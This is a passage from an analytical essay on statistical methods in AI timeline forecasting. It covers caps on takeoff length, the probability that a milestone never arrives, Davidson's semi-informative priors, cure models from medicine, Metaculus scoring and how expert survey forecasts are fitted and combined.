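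In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Halstead limited the length of the model's "takeoff" instead of adding time to it. Takeoff is the time from an Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought some of the model's takeoffs were too long because it leaves out the automation of chip research and production. For each simulated history, he drew a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability, and shortened any takeoff that exceeded it.

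Halstead also suspected that the model omits steps in real AI research that must happen one after another. To allow for them, he gave each history a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months.

The two limits affect opposite ends of the distribution. A takeoff longer than ten years remains possible only if the maximum is infinite, so the cap cuts the probability of such takeoffs by three quarters, for example from 20% to 5%. The floor delays only fast takeoffs. In a quarter of cases it adds four months to a two-month takeoff, but it never changes one that already takes eight months.

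Both limits correct the technical forecast, but a limit would also suit some interruptions. If a law required at least six months of safety testing between the two milestones, and companies could run the tests while continuing their research, a floor would describe the law's effect better than an added delay.

One sympathetic reviewer complained that *AI 2027* left out interruptions and was unrealistically smooth. The scenario was written by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, which the reviewer compared to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. Real events over the same months might include tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan or an important chief executive's criminal conviction. Some surprises could speed AI up, but the reviewer thought they couldn't speed it up as much as strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation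 could slow it down.

The complaint about the story is right, but it doesn't follow that *AI 2027* should have included a particular shock. If twenty shocks each have an independent 5% chance of happening, the most likely single history contains no shocks and has a probability of 36%. Each history with one particular shock and no others has a probability of 1.9%, but the chance of at least one shock is 64%. A scenario writer who picks the most likely history will therefore leave out the shocks, while a forecaster who wants the median arrival date has to account for them. The reviewer made the same point, and expected people to look back on *AI 2027* as too fast because some unlikely event had happened.

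The reviewer also used shocks to explain why the scenario reaches its climax in 2027 although the median forecast was around 2030 or 2031. Shocks can account for only part of that gap, because the most likely arrival date can fall before the median even without them. In Lifland's April 2025 simulations, which assumed no catastrophes or deliberate slowdowns, the most likely years were 2026 and 2027, while the medians were August 2027 and December 2028. In the running example without interruptions, the density peaks at 6 years and the median is 10.1 years.

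A delay caused by a shortage of chips would begin some time after the shock, because companies would keep using the chips they already had. The reviewer had forecast that trouble around Taiwan would slow AI progress by September 2027, but corrected this after another researcher pointed out the lag. In the running example, 20% of worlds have reached the milestone by year 5 and 33% by year 7, so if a blockade in year 5 takes two years to slow research, a further 12% of worlds reach the milestone before it has any effect.

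## A fixed probability that the milestone never arrives

A delay, however long, leaves the arrival time T finite. A fixed no-arrival probability, q, makes T infinite in a chosen share of futures, however fast research goes. In all other futures the milestone arrives at the uninterrupted time X, so

F_T(t) = (1 − q) × F_X(t).

Every point on the curve shrinks by the same proportion, and the ceiling is 1 − q.

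### What happens to the percentiles

F_T reaches 0.5 when F_X reaches 0.5/(1 − q), so the median of T is a percentile of X above the 50th. In the running example, let q be 20.3%, the share of futures that a 2% yearly risk of derailment would stop. Then 0.5/0.797 is 62.7%, so the median of T is the 62.7th percentile of X, which is 12.8 years. The milestone arrives within 10 years with probability 39.6% and within 20 years with probability 67.4%, compared with 49.6% and 84.5% if nothing can prevent it.

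The yearly risk gave a median of only 11.4 years for the same no-arrival probability, because it mostly stopped slow futures that would have reached the milestone after the median anyway. A fixed q removes fast and slow futures in equal proportion, so the median among the futures that reach the milestone stays at 10.1 years.

| No-arrival probability q | Median arrival | Arrival within 20 years |
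|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 years | 84.5% |
| 10% | 11.2 years | 76.1% |
| 20.3% | 12.8 years | 67.4% |
| 30% | 15.0 years | 59.2% |
| 40% | 19.4 years | 50.7% |
| 49% | 35.1 years | 43.1% |
| 50% | none | 42.3% |

Raising q from 0 to 20% adds less than three years to the median, while raising it from 40% to 49% adds almost sixteen. If q is 50% or more, the cumulative probability of arrival never reaches 50%, so there is no median. A forecaster whose q is near 50% should therefore publish the probability of arrival by various dates, since a small change in q would move the median by decades.

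The same rule applies to any other percentile p, which exists only if p is below 1 − q. Readers can use this to find an upper limit on q in a forecast that doesn't mention it. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast had a 90th percentile of 2085, so its q was below 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050, so his q was at most 6%. The true values would be lower, because the 10% and 6% also include arrivals after 2085 and 2050.

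### Why the mean becomes infinite

People often say that they have a "two-year timeline" without saying which statistic they mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note from April 2026, points out that it can't be the ordinary mean if the speaker thinks AGI might never arrive. The mean of T is (1 − q) times the mean of X, plus q times infinity, which is infinite for any q above zero, even one in a million. The note adds that if a modeller instead leaves the arrival date undefined in futures where AGI never arrives, the mean is undefined too.

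A modeller might try to avoid this by replacing infinity with a large number. In the running example, with q at 20.3%, using 100 years for the futures without an arrival gives a mean of about 30 years, and using 1,000 years gives more than 210. The mean then depends mostly on the modeller's arbitrary choice of number.

The note suggests two statistics that still work: the mean among futures in which AGI arrives, and the median of all futures. Its author guesses that most people mean the median, since several well-known forecasting sites and surveys use it. One reader replied that he usually thinks of the mode, the most likely date, which tends to be earlier. In the running example, the mode is 6 years, the median among arrivals is 10.1, the mean among arrivals is 12.0 and the median of all futures is 12.8, so people who agree on every probability could still quote four different timelines.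 The note recommends stating any substantial chance of "never" next to the number, which would remove most of the confusion.

### What the probability can stand for

A milestone may never arrive because it is impossible, because governments permanently ban the work, or because civilisation ends first. The formula covers all these causes with one fixed probability, q, which suits some better than others.

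If the milestone is impossible, X is infinite even if no outside event stops the work. A fixed q describes this well, since whether something is possible doesn't depend on how many years people spend trying. F_X must then cover only futures in which the milestone is possible. If some runs of the technical model already never reach the milestone, a separate allowance for impossibility counts them twice.

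A permanent ban fits the formula if one early decision settles whether it happens, such as a treaty conference next year that either agrees the ban or fails for good. If governments could impose the ban in any year, a yearly risk is more accurate. The end of civilisation almost always calls for a yearly risk too, because a fixed 1% would remove 1% of the arrivals due next year, even though civilisation would have faced only one year of danger by then.

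A ban may also be more likely when progress is fast, in which case q differs between futures and the median depends on which futures have the higher q, as well as on the overall q. Suppose q is 30% in the faster half of the running example, where AI alarms governments, and 10% in the slower half. The overall no-arrival probability is then 20%, and the median is 13.7 years. The median would be 12.7 years if q were 20% in both halves, and 11.5 years if the 30% and 10% were swapped.

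When there are several possible causes, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the conditional chances of avoiding each one, as with the factors for a deadline. With a 5% chance that the milestone is impossible, a 4% chance of a permanent ban if it is possible, and a 1% chance that civilisation ends if neither applies, q is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99, or 9.7%. The separate figures are worth publishing because different evidence affects each one. For example, a breakthrough in AI should reduce the chance that the milestone is impossible, but it might raise the chance of a ban.

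### How much a pause adds by 2050

The same formula can describe a pause that ends, as long as the question is about a single date. In an online discussion of whether to pause AI, one participant took the chance of AGI by 2050 to be 95% if nobody pauses the research, and supposed that a pause would always hold until then. With P(pause) as the chance of such a pause, the chance of reaching 2050 without AGI is

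5% × (1 − P(pause)) + 100% × P(pause) = 5% + 95% × P(pause).

The chance of reaching 2050 without AGI is 10% when P(pause) is 1/19, or 5.3%. The participant described this as the point beyond which most of that chance comes from pausing. More exactly, the possibility of a pause doubles the original 5% at this point. Pauses occur in half of the futures without AGI when P(pause) is slightly lower, at 1/21, because a few of the futures with a pause would have reached 2050 without AGI anyway.

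The result depends heavily on the assumed 95% chance of AGI by 2050 without a pause. Another participant thought that figure too confident and put the chance of a coordinated pause of more than three decades at about 3%. Combining 3% with the 95% gives a 7.9% chance of no AGI by 2050, and a pause occurs in 38% of those futures. If the chance of AGI without a pause is 80%, the chance of no AGI by 2050 rises to 22.4%, and a pause occurs in 13% of those futures. A pause is therefore less necessary to explain a late arrival when a forecaster is less certain about technical progress.

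A pause may also fail to prevent AGI. If the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% without a pause and 30% with one, the chance of no AGI by then is 20% + 50% × P(pause). P(pause) would have to be 40% to double the chance of no AGI from 20% to 40%.

The participants also disagreed about whether to estimate the probability of a pause. The one who favoured a pause compared this to estimating the chance of one's own divorce, and thought people shouldn't forecast what they can decide. The other replied that he could still estimate the chance of a pause assuming a bus hit him tomorrow, and his answer remained 3%. Leaving oneself out of the estimate is a sensible way to separate a forecast from a plan for anyone who has little influence on the outcome.

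P(pause) can't be used as q, however, because a pause that lasts beyond 2050 may still end. If one in ten of these pauses never ended, a 3% chance of such a pause would add only 0.3 percentage points to q.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Before today's detailed simulations, a prominent report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), made the chance that AGI never arrives an explicit input to its forecast. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learns once a year how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asked what probability of AGI by a given year would be reasonable on that evidence alone.

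In the basic version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so after n failures the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years.

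He replaced the built-in 50% with a *first-trial probability* of 1/N, which he chose by looking at comparable projects. He also added a number v, the "virtual successes", which controls how firmly the initial estimate holds. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v).

If N is 100, a hundred failures lower the chance from 1/100 to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson mostly set v to 1, because he thought a century of failure should change a forecaster's estimate noticeably but not drastically.

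Davidson's evidence for N came from several kinds of project. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years. Technologies that transformed work and society had been rare enough to suggest a chance below 1/130 a year. An unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

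With N at 300 and v at 1, the chance of success in the year after 64 failures is 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is

(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379 = 95.8%,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a widely accessible summary, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, apparently confusing the input with this result. The slip matters to anyone rebuilding the model, since a first-trial probability of 4% would give AGI a 15% chance by 2036.

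Davidson also defined trials in terms of effort. When each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as a trial, the chance by 2036 rises to 8%, because the field was growing quickly. When each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run counts as a trial, the chance rises to 15%. His final estimate, which combined these versions, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

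These dates are now of historical interest. The method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, which Davidson named as a weakness. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. Given the progress since, it is now a reason to think those probabilities are too low.

### Adding the chance that AGI is impossible

All the versions described so far imply that AGI will arrive eventually if the effort keeps growing without limit. To allow for impossibility, Davidson gave it an initial weight of 20% and left 80% for the model with N at 300. If AGI is possible, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 299/363, or 82.4%. If it is impossible, failure is certain. By Bayes' rule, the weight on impossibility in 2020 is

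0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.824) = 23%.

The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 77% of 4.2%, or 3.2%. This is the mixture formula again, with q at 23%.

The weight on impossibility rises so little because success within 64 years was always unlikely under the model. A first-trial probability of 1/10 would have made success likely long ago, so the same failures would have raised the weight from 20% to 67%. Davidson thought such a large change implausible and therefore preferred first-trial probabilities below 1/20. He also argued for a small initial weight, since human beings show that general intelligence can exist. Their existence is strong evidence that a physical system can do the work, but weaker evidence that a machine could do it as cheaply as a person, which his definition also requires.

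### A slow tail without a ceiling

In his final estimate, Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. The updates he reports for the individual versions imply that this weight had grown to about 13% by 2020. His 80% chance of no AGI by 2100 is therefore roughly 13 percentage points for "never" and 67 for "after 2100".

A graph of the forecast wouldn't show that split. Epoch AI's summary gives cumulative probabilities of about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. The ceiling is about 87%, but the curve climbs so slowly that a reader could easily think it levels off near 20%.

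The slow climb comes from uncertainty about how hard AGI is. With yearly trials, N at 300 and v at 1, the chance that AGI takes more than Y years from 1956 is 299/(299 + Y). The chance that a ban of unknown strength lasts more than a given time has the same form. There is a one-in-three chance that AGI takes more than 600 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000, but the chance falls towards zero as Y grows, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually in the model. Starting from 2020 without AGI, the probability that it has arrived is 18% by 2100 and reaches 50% in about 2383.

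Trials based on researchers' work have an even slower tail. Davidson supposed that the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. After that, each 1% increase in their total work takes longer than the one before. The chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 51%, and the chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years is still 41%. In practice, that 41% is a probability that AGI never arrives, although in the model the probability of AGI over unlimited time is still 100% if research continues.

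A modeller who reuses the forecast can add a separate q without counting the same futures twice, because the forecast's tail contains only arrivals. But if they set q to the probability remaining in 2100, they would treat all of Davidson's late arrivals as permanent failures.

### When an equation supplies the probability

Davidson chose his weight on impossibility by judgement, but in a model of economic history a chance of "never" can follow from the equation itself. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted such a model to estimates of world economic output over thousands of years. The event in his model is a growth explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. He doesn't expect infinite output, but thinks the result may point to a great increase, with AI as its most plausible cause.

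Three forces act on output Y in the model:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The term with s represents reinvestment. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms, which produces the explosion. The term with δ, which is negative in Roodman's estimates, represents steady decay. The last term adds random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention. Some simulated histories explode, while in others decay outweighs reinvestment and the economy never explodes. Roodman gives the latter an explosion date of infinity and includes them when he calculates the median, as a timeline modeller should.

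The chance of never exploding depends on the starting point. When Roodman fitted the model to data from 1 million BCE onward, the chance from that date was 97.8%. By his estimates, an economy without shocks would shrink if it produced less than about $80 million a year, in 1990 dollars, and the starting economy produced $50 million. Roodman prefers the fit that starts in 10,000 BCE. From that date the chance of no explosion is 1.6 in 10 billion, and from 2019 it is about 10⁻⁶⁹, with a median explosion year of 2047.

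The 10⁻⁶⁹ figure is too small to use as q, because it is a probability inside the model and assumes that the equation is right. The random shocks in this kind of equation accumulate gradually and never make output jump, so an economy as large as today's has almost no way back below the tipping point. The model therefore excludes events such as a nuclear war that destroys most of the economy in a week. Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), also shows that the model fits some periods badly. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicts from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower. If there is even a 1% chance that the equation is wrong, and the chance of no explosion in that case is one half, q is about 0.5%, and the 10⁻⁶⁹ adds a negligible amount.

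### What medical data can and can't reveal

Doctors have far more data about events that may never happen. Some patients relapse after cancer treatment, while others are cured and never do. Standard survival models assume that everyone relapses eventually. According to *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates*, using these models when some patients are cured can make the disease look less aggressive than it is in the patients who can still relapse.

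*Cure models* avoid this by splitting the patients into two groups. *No cure for cure models* traces the approach to Boag and to Berkson and Gage, and describes the event time of a cured patient as infinite. With q as the cured share and S_u as the survival function of the uncured, the share of all patients who haven't relapsed by time t is

S(t) = q + (1 − q) × S_u(t).

This is the timeline mixture written in terms of survival, with relapse in place of arrival. A cure here means that relapse never happens. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* applies a model of this kind to children with leukaemia.

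Nobody can observe a cure directly. A relapse proves that the patient wasn't cured, but a patient who is still well at the end of the study may be cured or may relapse later. *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects* therefore treats the status of every such patient as unknown. Statisticians look for a plateau, a level at which the survival curve stops falling. According to *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, the height of the plateau estimates the cured share only if the study has lasted long enough.

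The running example shows how long that can be. Of 1,000 hypothetical patients, 203 are cured and the other 797 relapse at times that follow the distribution of X. After 10 years, 604 are still well, but 401 of them will relapse later. After 20 years, 326 are well, and 123 of them will relapse. The height of the curve comes close to the true cured share only after about 40 years, when 211 are well and 8 of them will relapse.

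Even then, the doctors can't be sure that the 203 patients are cured. They could all have a slow form of the disease that always returns after 60 years, and the survival curve would be the same until then. In general, if a study ends at time τ, the data are compatible with any cured share from zero up to S(τ), the share still well at that point. More patients would make the estimate of S(τ) more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. To narrow it, the doctors need either a longer study or an assumption about how late a relapse can occur, perhaps based on how the disease develops.

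Timeline forecasters are in a worse position, because they have one history of AI research instead of 1,000 patients, and the milestone hasn't arrived in it. They can use other technologies as additional cases, but only if the sample includes failures. Davidson acknowledged that his 11 successful technologies were a biased selection, and he tried to correct for it. Using such a list to estimate q would be like estimating a cure rate from only the patients who relapsed. A list of unfinished projects would help, but the impossible ones would look much like the slow ones. Alchemists failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, and they couldn't have known from those failures alone whether it was impossible or just far off.

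## Probability beyond the last date of the forecast

A forecaster can end the forecast at a fixed date, the horizon H, and report how much probability is left after it, without deciding how much of that remainder is "very late" and how much is "never". The forecast then gives a date for every percentile up to F(H), the cumulative probability of arrival by H. Any higher percentile falls after H, if it exists at all.

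In the running example with a 2% yearly risk of derailment, the chance of arrival within 20 years is 70.7%. A forecast that stops at 20 years can give the median, 11.4 years, and even the 70th percentile, but it reports both the 75th and 90th percentiles as ">20". The 75th percentile is actually 24.3 years, while the 90th has no date at all because only 79.7% of futures ever reach the milestone.

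Of the 29.3% beyond year 20, 20.3 percentage points never arrive and 9.0 arrive late. (Those 9.0 points come from the 10.4% of futures in which work continues at year 20. The other 1.4 points derail later.) A reader who has only the total can't recover this split, because quite different models leave the same 29.3%:

| Model | Never arrives | Arrives after year 20 | Chance of eventual arrival if it hasn't come by year 20 |
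|---|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly risk of derailment | 20.3% | 9.0% | 31% |
| Fixed no-arrival probability of 16.4% | 16.4% | 12.9% | 44% |
| No interruptions, but slower research (scale of 8.1 years instead of 6) | 0% | 29.3% | 100% |

The split between late arrival and no arrival matters less when the horizon is later. At 40 years the first model has 20.7% left, and only 0.4 percentage points of that is the chance of a later arrival. When the horizon is very near, readers can usually guess that much of the remainder means late arrival. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That leaves 35–65% beyond a date little more than a year away, and nobody would take most of it to mean "never". With a horizon of 2100, it is much harder to guess how much of the remainder means "never".

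At the least, a forecaster can publish F(H), the probability of arrival by the horizon, next to the open percentile. Epoch AI does this in its summary of an older forecast of transformative AI, which started from the computation that nature needed to produce intelligence. The 90th percentile is ">2100", and the probability by 2100 is 78%. Readers can tell that the remaining 22% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all, but not how it is split between them.

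### The "beyond 2050" results in *AI 2027*

The April 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* gave only medians and 80% intervals in its summary table. Four of the eight intervals in the original version of that table now end in ">2050". Lifland and Jurkovic produced some of the forecasts with a model that extends the trend in task length, and others with a "benchmarks-and-gaps" model, which starts from the date when AI masters a set of research tasks and adds the time needed to cope with real work. They also asked three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

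As with Lifland's December 2025 forecast, the percentiles put an upper limit on each no-arrival probability:

| Forecast of a superhuman coder | Median | 90th percentile | Upper limit on "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, task-length model, April | 2027 | 2039 | 10% |
| Lifland, benchmarks-and-gaps, April | 2028 | >2050 | 50% |
| Lifland, all things considered, April | 2030 | >2050 (first published as 2050) | 50% (at first 10%) |
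| Jurkovic, all things considered, April | 2028 | 2040 | 10% |
| FutureSearch, all things considered, April | 2033 | >2050 | 50% |
| Lifland, task-length model, May | 2029 | 2052 | 10% |
| Lifland, benchmarks-and-gaps, May | 2030 | 2095 | 10% |

Four days after publication, Lifland and Jurkovic corrected the 90th percentile in the third row from 2050 to ">2050". The original entry meant that exactly 10% of the probability lay beyond 2050, whereas the corrected one means that more than 10% does. The only other limit in the table comes from the median of 2030, which leaves at most half of the probability for later years, so the true figure could be 11% or 45%.

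The May figure of 2095 is more informative than April's ">2050", although it sounds more pessimistic, because it implies a probability of at most 10% for "never". Readers can't use it to infer what the April entry stood for, because Lifland changed the model between the two forecasts. With the April cut-off, both May results would have appeared as ">2050", although they are 43 years apart.

Dates this far out are also less precise than they look. Lifland measured the effect of each May change with 5,000 simulated histories, which gives the cumulative probability at the 90th percentile a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the model put 0.1% of its probability on each year around 2095, that error alone would move the 90th-percentile date by about four years in either direction.

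Every run of both models eventually arrives. In the task-length model, AI systems in early 2025 could handle 15-minute tasks, and a superhuman coder required some larger task length. Lifland's 80% interval for that length ran up to 1,200 years of work, which is 23 doublings away. At nine months per doubling, the slow end of the range, this takes 17 years. But the model also gave a 10% chance that each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, in which case the same 23 doublings take 61 years, leaving aside any change in the pace of research. Such a run still arrives, in the 2080s, because a finite number of doublings takes a finite time. The gaps in the other model are also finite, so its ">2050" consists entirely of late arrivals.

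That reasoning doesn't apply to the all-things-considered forecasts, which rest on judgement and allow for geopolitics. Their ">2050" may include the probability of a permanent ban, which no calculation can separate from the rest. The FutureSearch entry is also ambiguous because it may be an average of three people's probabilities. If so, a single forecaster with more than 30% beyond 2050 could produce it, even if the other two have none.

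### Dates outside the range on Metaculus

On Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, a question about a date has a range, and each end of the range can be open or closed. Forecasters can assign probability outside the range, but only beyond an open end. If the upper end is open, the table under the graph has a separate row for the total probability after the last date in the range.

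A forecasting question with a last date may resolve as "later than the range". A Metaculus question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as "> March 29, 2022" because the booster hadn't flown by that date. It flew in April 2023, but the question would have resolved the same way if SpaceX had scrapped the booster.

The scoring doesn't separate the two cases either. If the event happens within the range, the score depends on the logarithm of the density the forecaster gave to the correct date. Outside the range, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform collects no densities and treats the total probability there as the answer to a yes/no question. A forecaster who put 1.7% beyond the range gets a log score of ln(0.017), or about −4.1, whether the event comes a year after the range ends or never.

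The 1.7% comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question whose range ends in December 2199. In February 2025 its median was April 2030, its middle half ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and 1.7% of the probability lay beyond the upper bound. The median on Metaculus had moved to June 2033 by October 2025, but in early December 2026 the question's headline estimate was back at almost the same date as in February 2025, 15 April 2030. A median can return to its old value while the tail grows or shrinks, so the headline date does not show whether the 1.7% has changed.

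There are reasons not to lean on that figure. The log score rewards honest forecasts on average, but here much of the reward is due in 2199. Consider a forecaster who believes that 5% lies beyond the range, reports 1.7%, and spreads the difference over the range in proportion. If AGI arrives within the range, her log score is higher by ln(0.983/0.95), or 0.03. If it doesn't, her score is lower by ln(0.05/0.017), or 1.08. Honesty has the better average, but she won't live to see the loss. (Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every forecast, which barely changes this.)

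Metaculus' interface may also add probability beyond the last date, because forecasters build their distributions from up to five logistic curves, which have tails in both directions. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1.5% after 2200. It also showed 0.1% before March 2020, even though that date had passed and the question was still open. The tails can produce that 0.1% without any forecaster believing it, and they may also account for part of the 1.5%.

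### How a fitted curve fills in the tail

Surveys usually collect even less about the tail, and the rest comes from a fitted curve. In the expert survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave only three points for each milestone. Half named the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labour. Since the first round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, the survey team has fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points by least squares and averaged the resulting curves.

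A gamma curve always climbs to 100%, so the fit assigns any probability a respondent leaves beyond the last point to specific later dates. For example, an imaginary respondent might give the median answers for full automation of labour in the 2023 survey: 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 94 years matches these almost exactly, with 0.5%, 2.0% and 10.0%. It also implies a median of 158 years and a 90th percentile of 366 years, though the respondent expressed no view on either.

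A model with an 80% chance of no arrival matches the same answers at least as well. If the remaining 20% follows a gamma distribution with shape 3 and scale 18.7 years, the probabilities are 0.3%, 1.9% and 10.0%. After 366 years, this model gives a 20% chance of arrival and the other gives 90%, a difference due entirely to the choice of curve.

In other cases the fit overrides what the respondent did state. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found a respondent who thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, cutting the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

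A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but generally not all three. The *loss function*, which measures how bad a miss is, decides where the error goes. The survey team used the squared difference between the stated probability p and the fitted probability p̂:

(p − p̂)².

Under least squares, turning 90% into 99.98% adds 0.00996 to the error, about the same as the 0.01 added by turning 50% into 60%, though the second change multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve couldn't fit all three points well, least squares tended to fit two closely and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor for this reason.

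He recommends the log loss instead:

−[p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)].

This is smallest when p̂ equals p, and it rises steeply when the fit gives almost no probability to an outcome the respondent thought possible. Changing 90% to 99.98% raises it 0.53 above its minimum, while changing 50% to 60% raises it 0.02, so the error in the tail now counts about 26 times as much as the other.

Adamczewski also replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" interpolated curves that pass through all three points. Neither change had much effect on the combined forecast. He suggests that most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. It is small partly because a fit can overshoot a 90% point by at most ten percentage points. If 15% of respondents had errors that large at the same date, the average would move by only 1.5 points. Their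 90% dates are scattered over centuries, so the shift at any one date is smaller still.

The more flexible curves are still useful for studying individual respondents or the tail, where the difference between 10% and 0.02% matters. But they assign no probability to "never", because they pass through the 90% point and then spread the last 10% over finite dates, as a gamma curve does.

### Combining forecasters when some mean "never"

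The raw answers suggest that some respondents meant "never". Among those asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to become 90% likely, the median answer was 100 years and the 85th percentile was 500, but the mean was about 1.01 million. For the 10% date, the mean was 508,000 years. A few enormous answers produce such means, and one answer of a billion years among a thousand respondents would be enough. The form had no "never" option, so anyone who entered a number that large was probably not forecasting a specific year.

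Averaging dates therefore does not work, because, as Adamczewski notes, the largest answers would dominate the result. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities at each date works better. If six of ten forecasters accept the running example without interruptions and four are certain that the milestone will never arrive, the average curve is the same as the curve for a single forecast with a 40% no-arrival probability, and it reaches 50% after 19.4 years.

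Taking the median forecast at each date gives a different result from taking the average. With six believers and four sceptics, the median curve is the believers' curve, which reaches 50% after 10.1 years and approaches 100%. If two believers become sceptics, the median curve stays at zero, while the ceiling of the average curve falls only from 60% to 40%.

Expert opinion on full automation of labour is close to this situation. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near one. The survey team's average curve reached 20% in 2051 but 80% only in 2843. An average can't pass 80% while a fifth of the respondents remain near zero, even if everyone else is certain. The survey's average reaches 80% because the gamma curves fitted to the sceptics' answers must eventually rise. If those respondents meant "never", the true average might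 not reach 80% at any date, so 2843 is a product of the fitting and a poor basis for planning.

Adamczewski's own summary combines the questions about full automation and high-level machine intelligence and uses the median. Its 20%, 50% and 80% dates are 2048, 2073 and 2103. He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether taken over probabilities at each date or over dates at each probability, but he has "very low" confidence that it improves on the average. A quarter of the individual curves still give 25% or less by 2103, so the narrower spread doesn't mean that the experts are surer than before. He therefore shows the range of the middle half around the median, which restores some of the information the median discards.

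Metaculus also bases its community forecast on a median, with more weight on recent entries. If 40% of its forecasters put a 30% probability beyond 2199 and the rest put 1% there, the median would be 1% and the average 12.6%. The community forecast can therefore put a small probability beyond the range even when a large minority of forecasters disagree.

Another way to combine forecasts, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme forecasts more influence than the ordinary average does. It combines 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. But one respondent who answers "never", or 0% at every date, makes the group's forecast 0%, and if another answers 100%, the result is undefined. Adamczewski could apply the method only after capping extreme answers, and the choice of cap largely determined the result.

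Another survey's method instead draws a single curve using the median shape and median scale of the fitted gamma distributions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that this curve rises more steeply than the average of the probabilities, and attributed part of the difference to the gamma function itself. Because the single curve is also a gamma curve, it must reach 100% even if a large minority of respondents expect no arrival.

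The average has the strongest case as an estimate of the ceiling, because the average of several no-arrival probabilities is the no-arrival probability of the combined forecast. However, it gives careless zeros the same weight as considered ones. A forecaster who prefers the median for that reason should also publish the spread of answers at the horizon.

### Asking about "never" directly

A survey can avoid much of this guesswork by asking one more question. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey of AI researchers, let respondents choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Someone who ticks "never" for the year by which the milestone is 90% likely may still expect it to arrive, because the tick means only that they put the chance of it ever arriving below 90%.

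Asking directly for the probability of no arrival is clearer. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, and separately how likely it was that none ever would (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median for "never" was 10% and the mean was 28.7%, so at least half of the researchers gave at most a 90% chance that such a system would ever exist. Yet the form that asked for the date by which the chance would reach 90% had no "never" option, and the median answer was 2100. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made these forecasts too early.

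The separate question about "never" lets us split the probability beyond the horizon into late arrival and no arrival. On average, researchers gave a 61.1% chance by 2100, which leaves 38.9%. Of that, 28.7% is "never" and about 10% is late arrival, so "never" makes up roughly three quarters of the remainder. The split is approximate because only some of the researchers answered the question about 2100. Subtracting medians would be worse, since they give 30% beyond 2100 and 10% for "never", which would make "never" only a third of the remainder. The figures don't carry over to an Automated Coder, since many people who expect AI to write all software doubt that it could feel anything.

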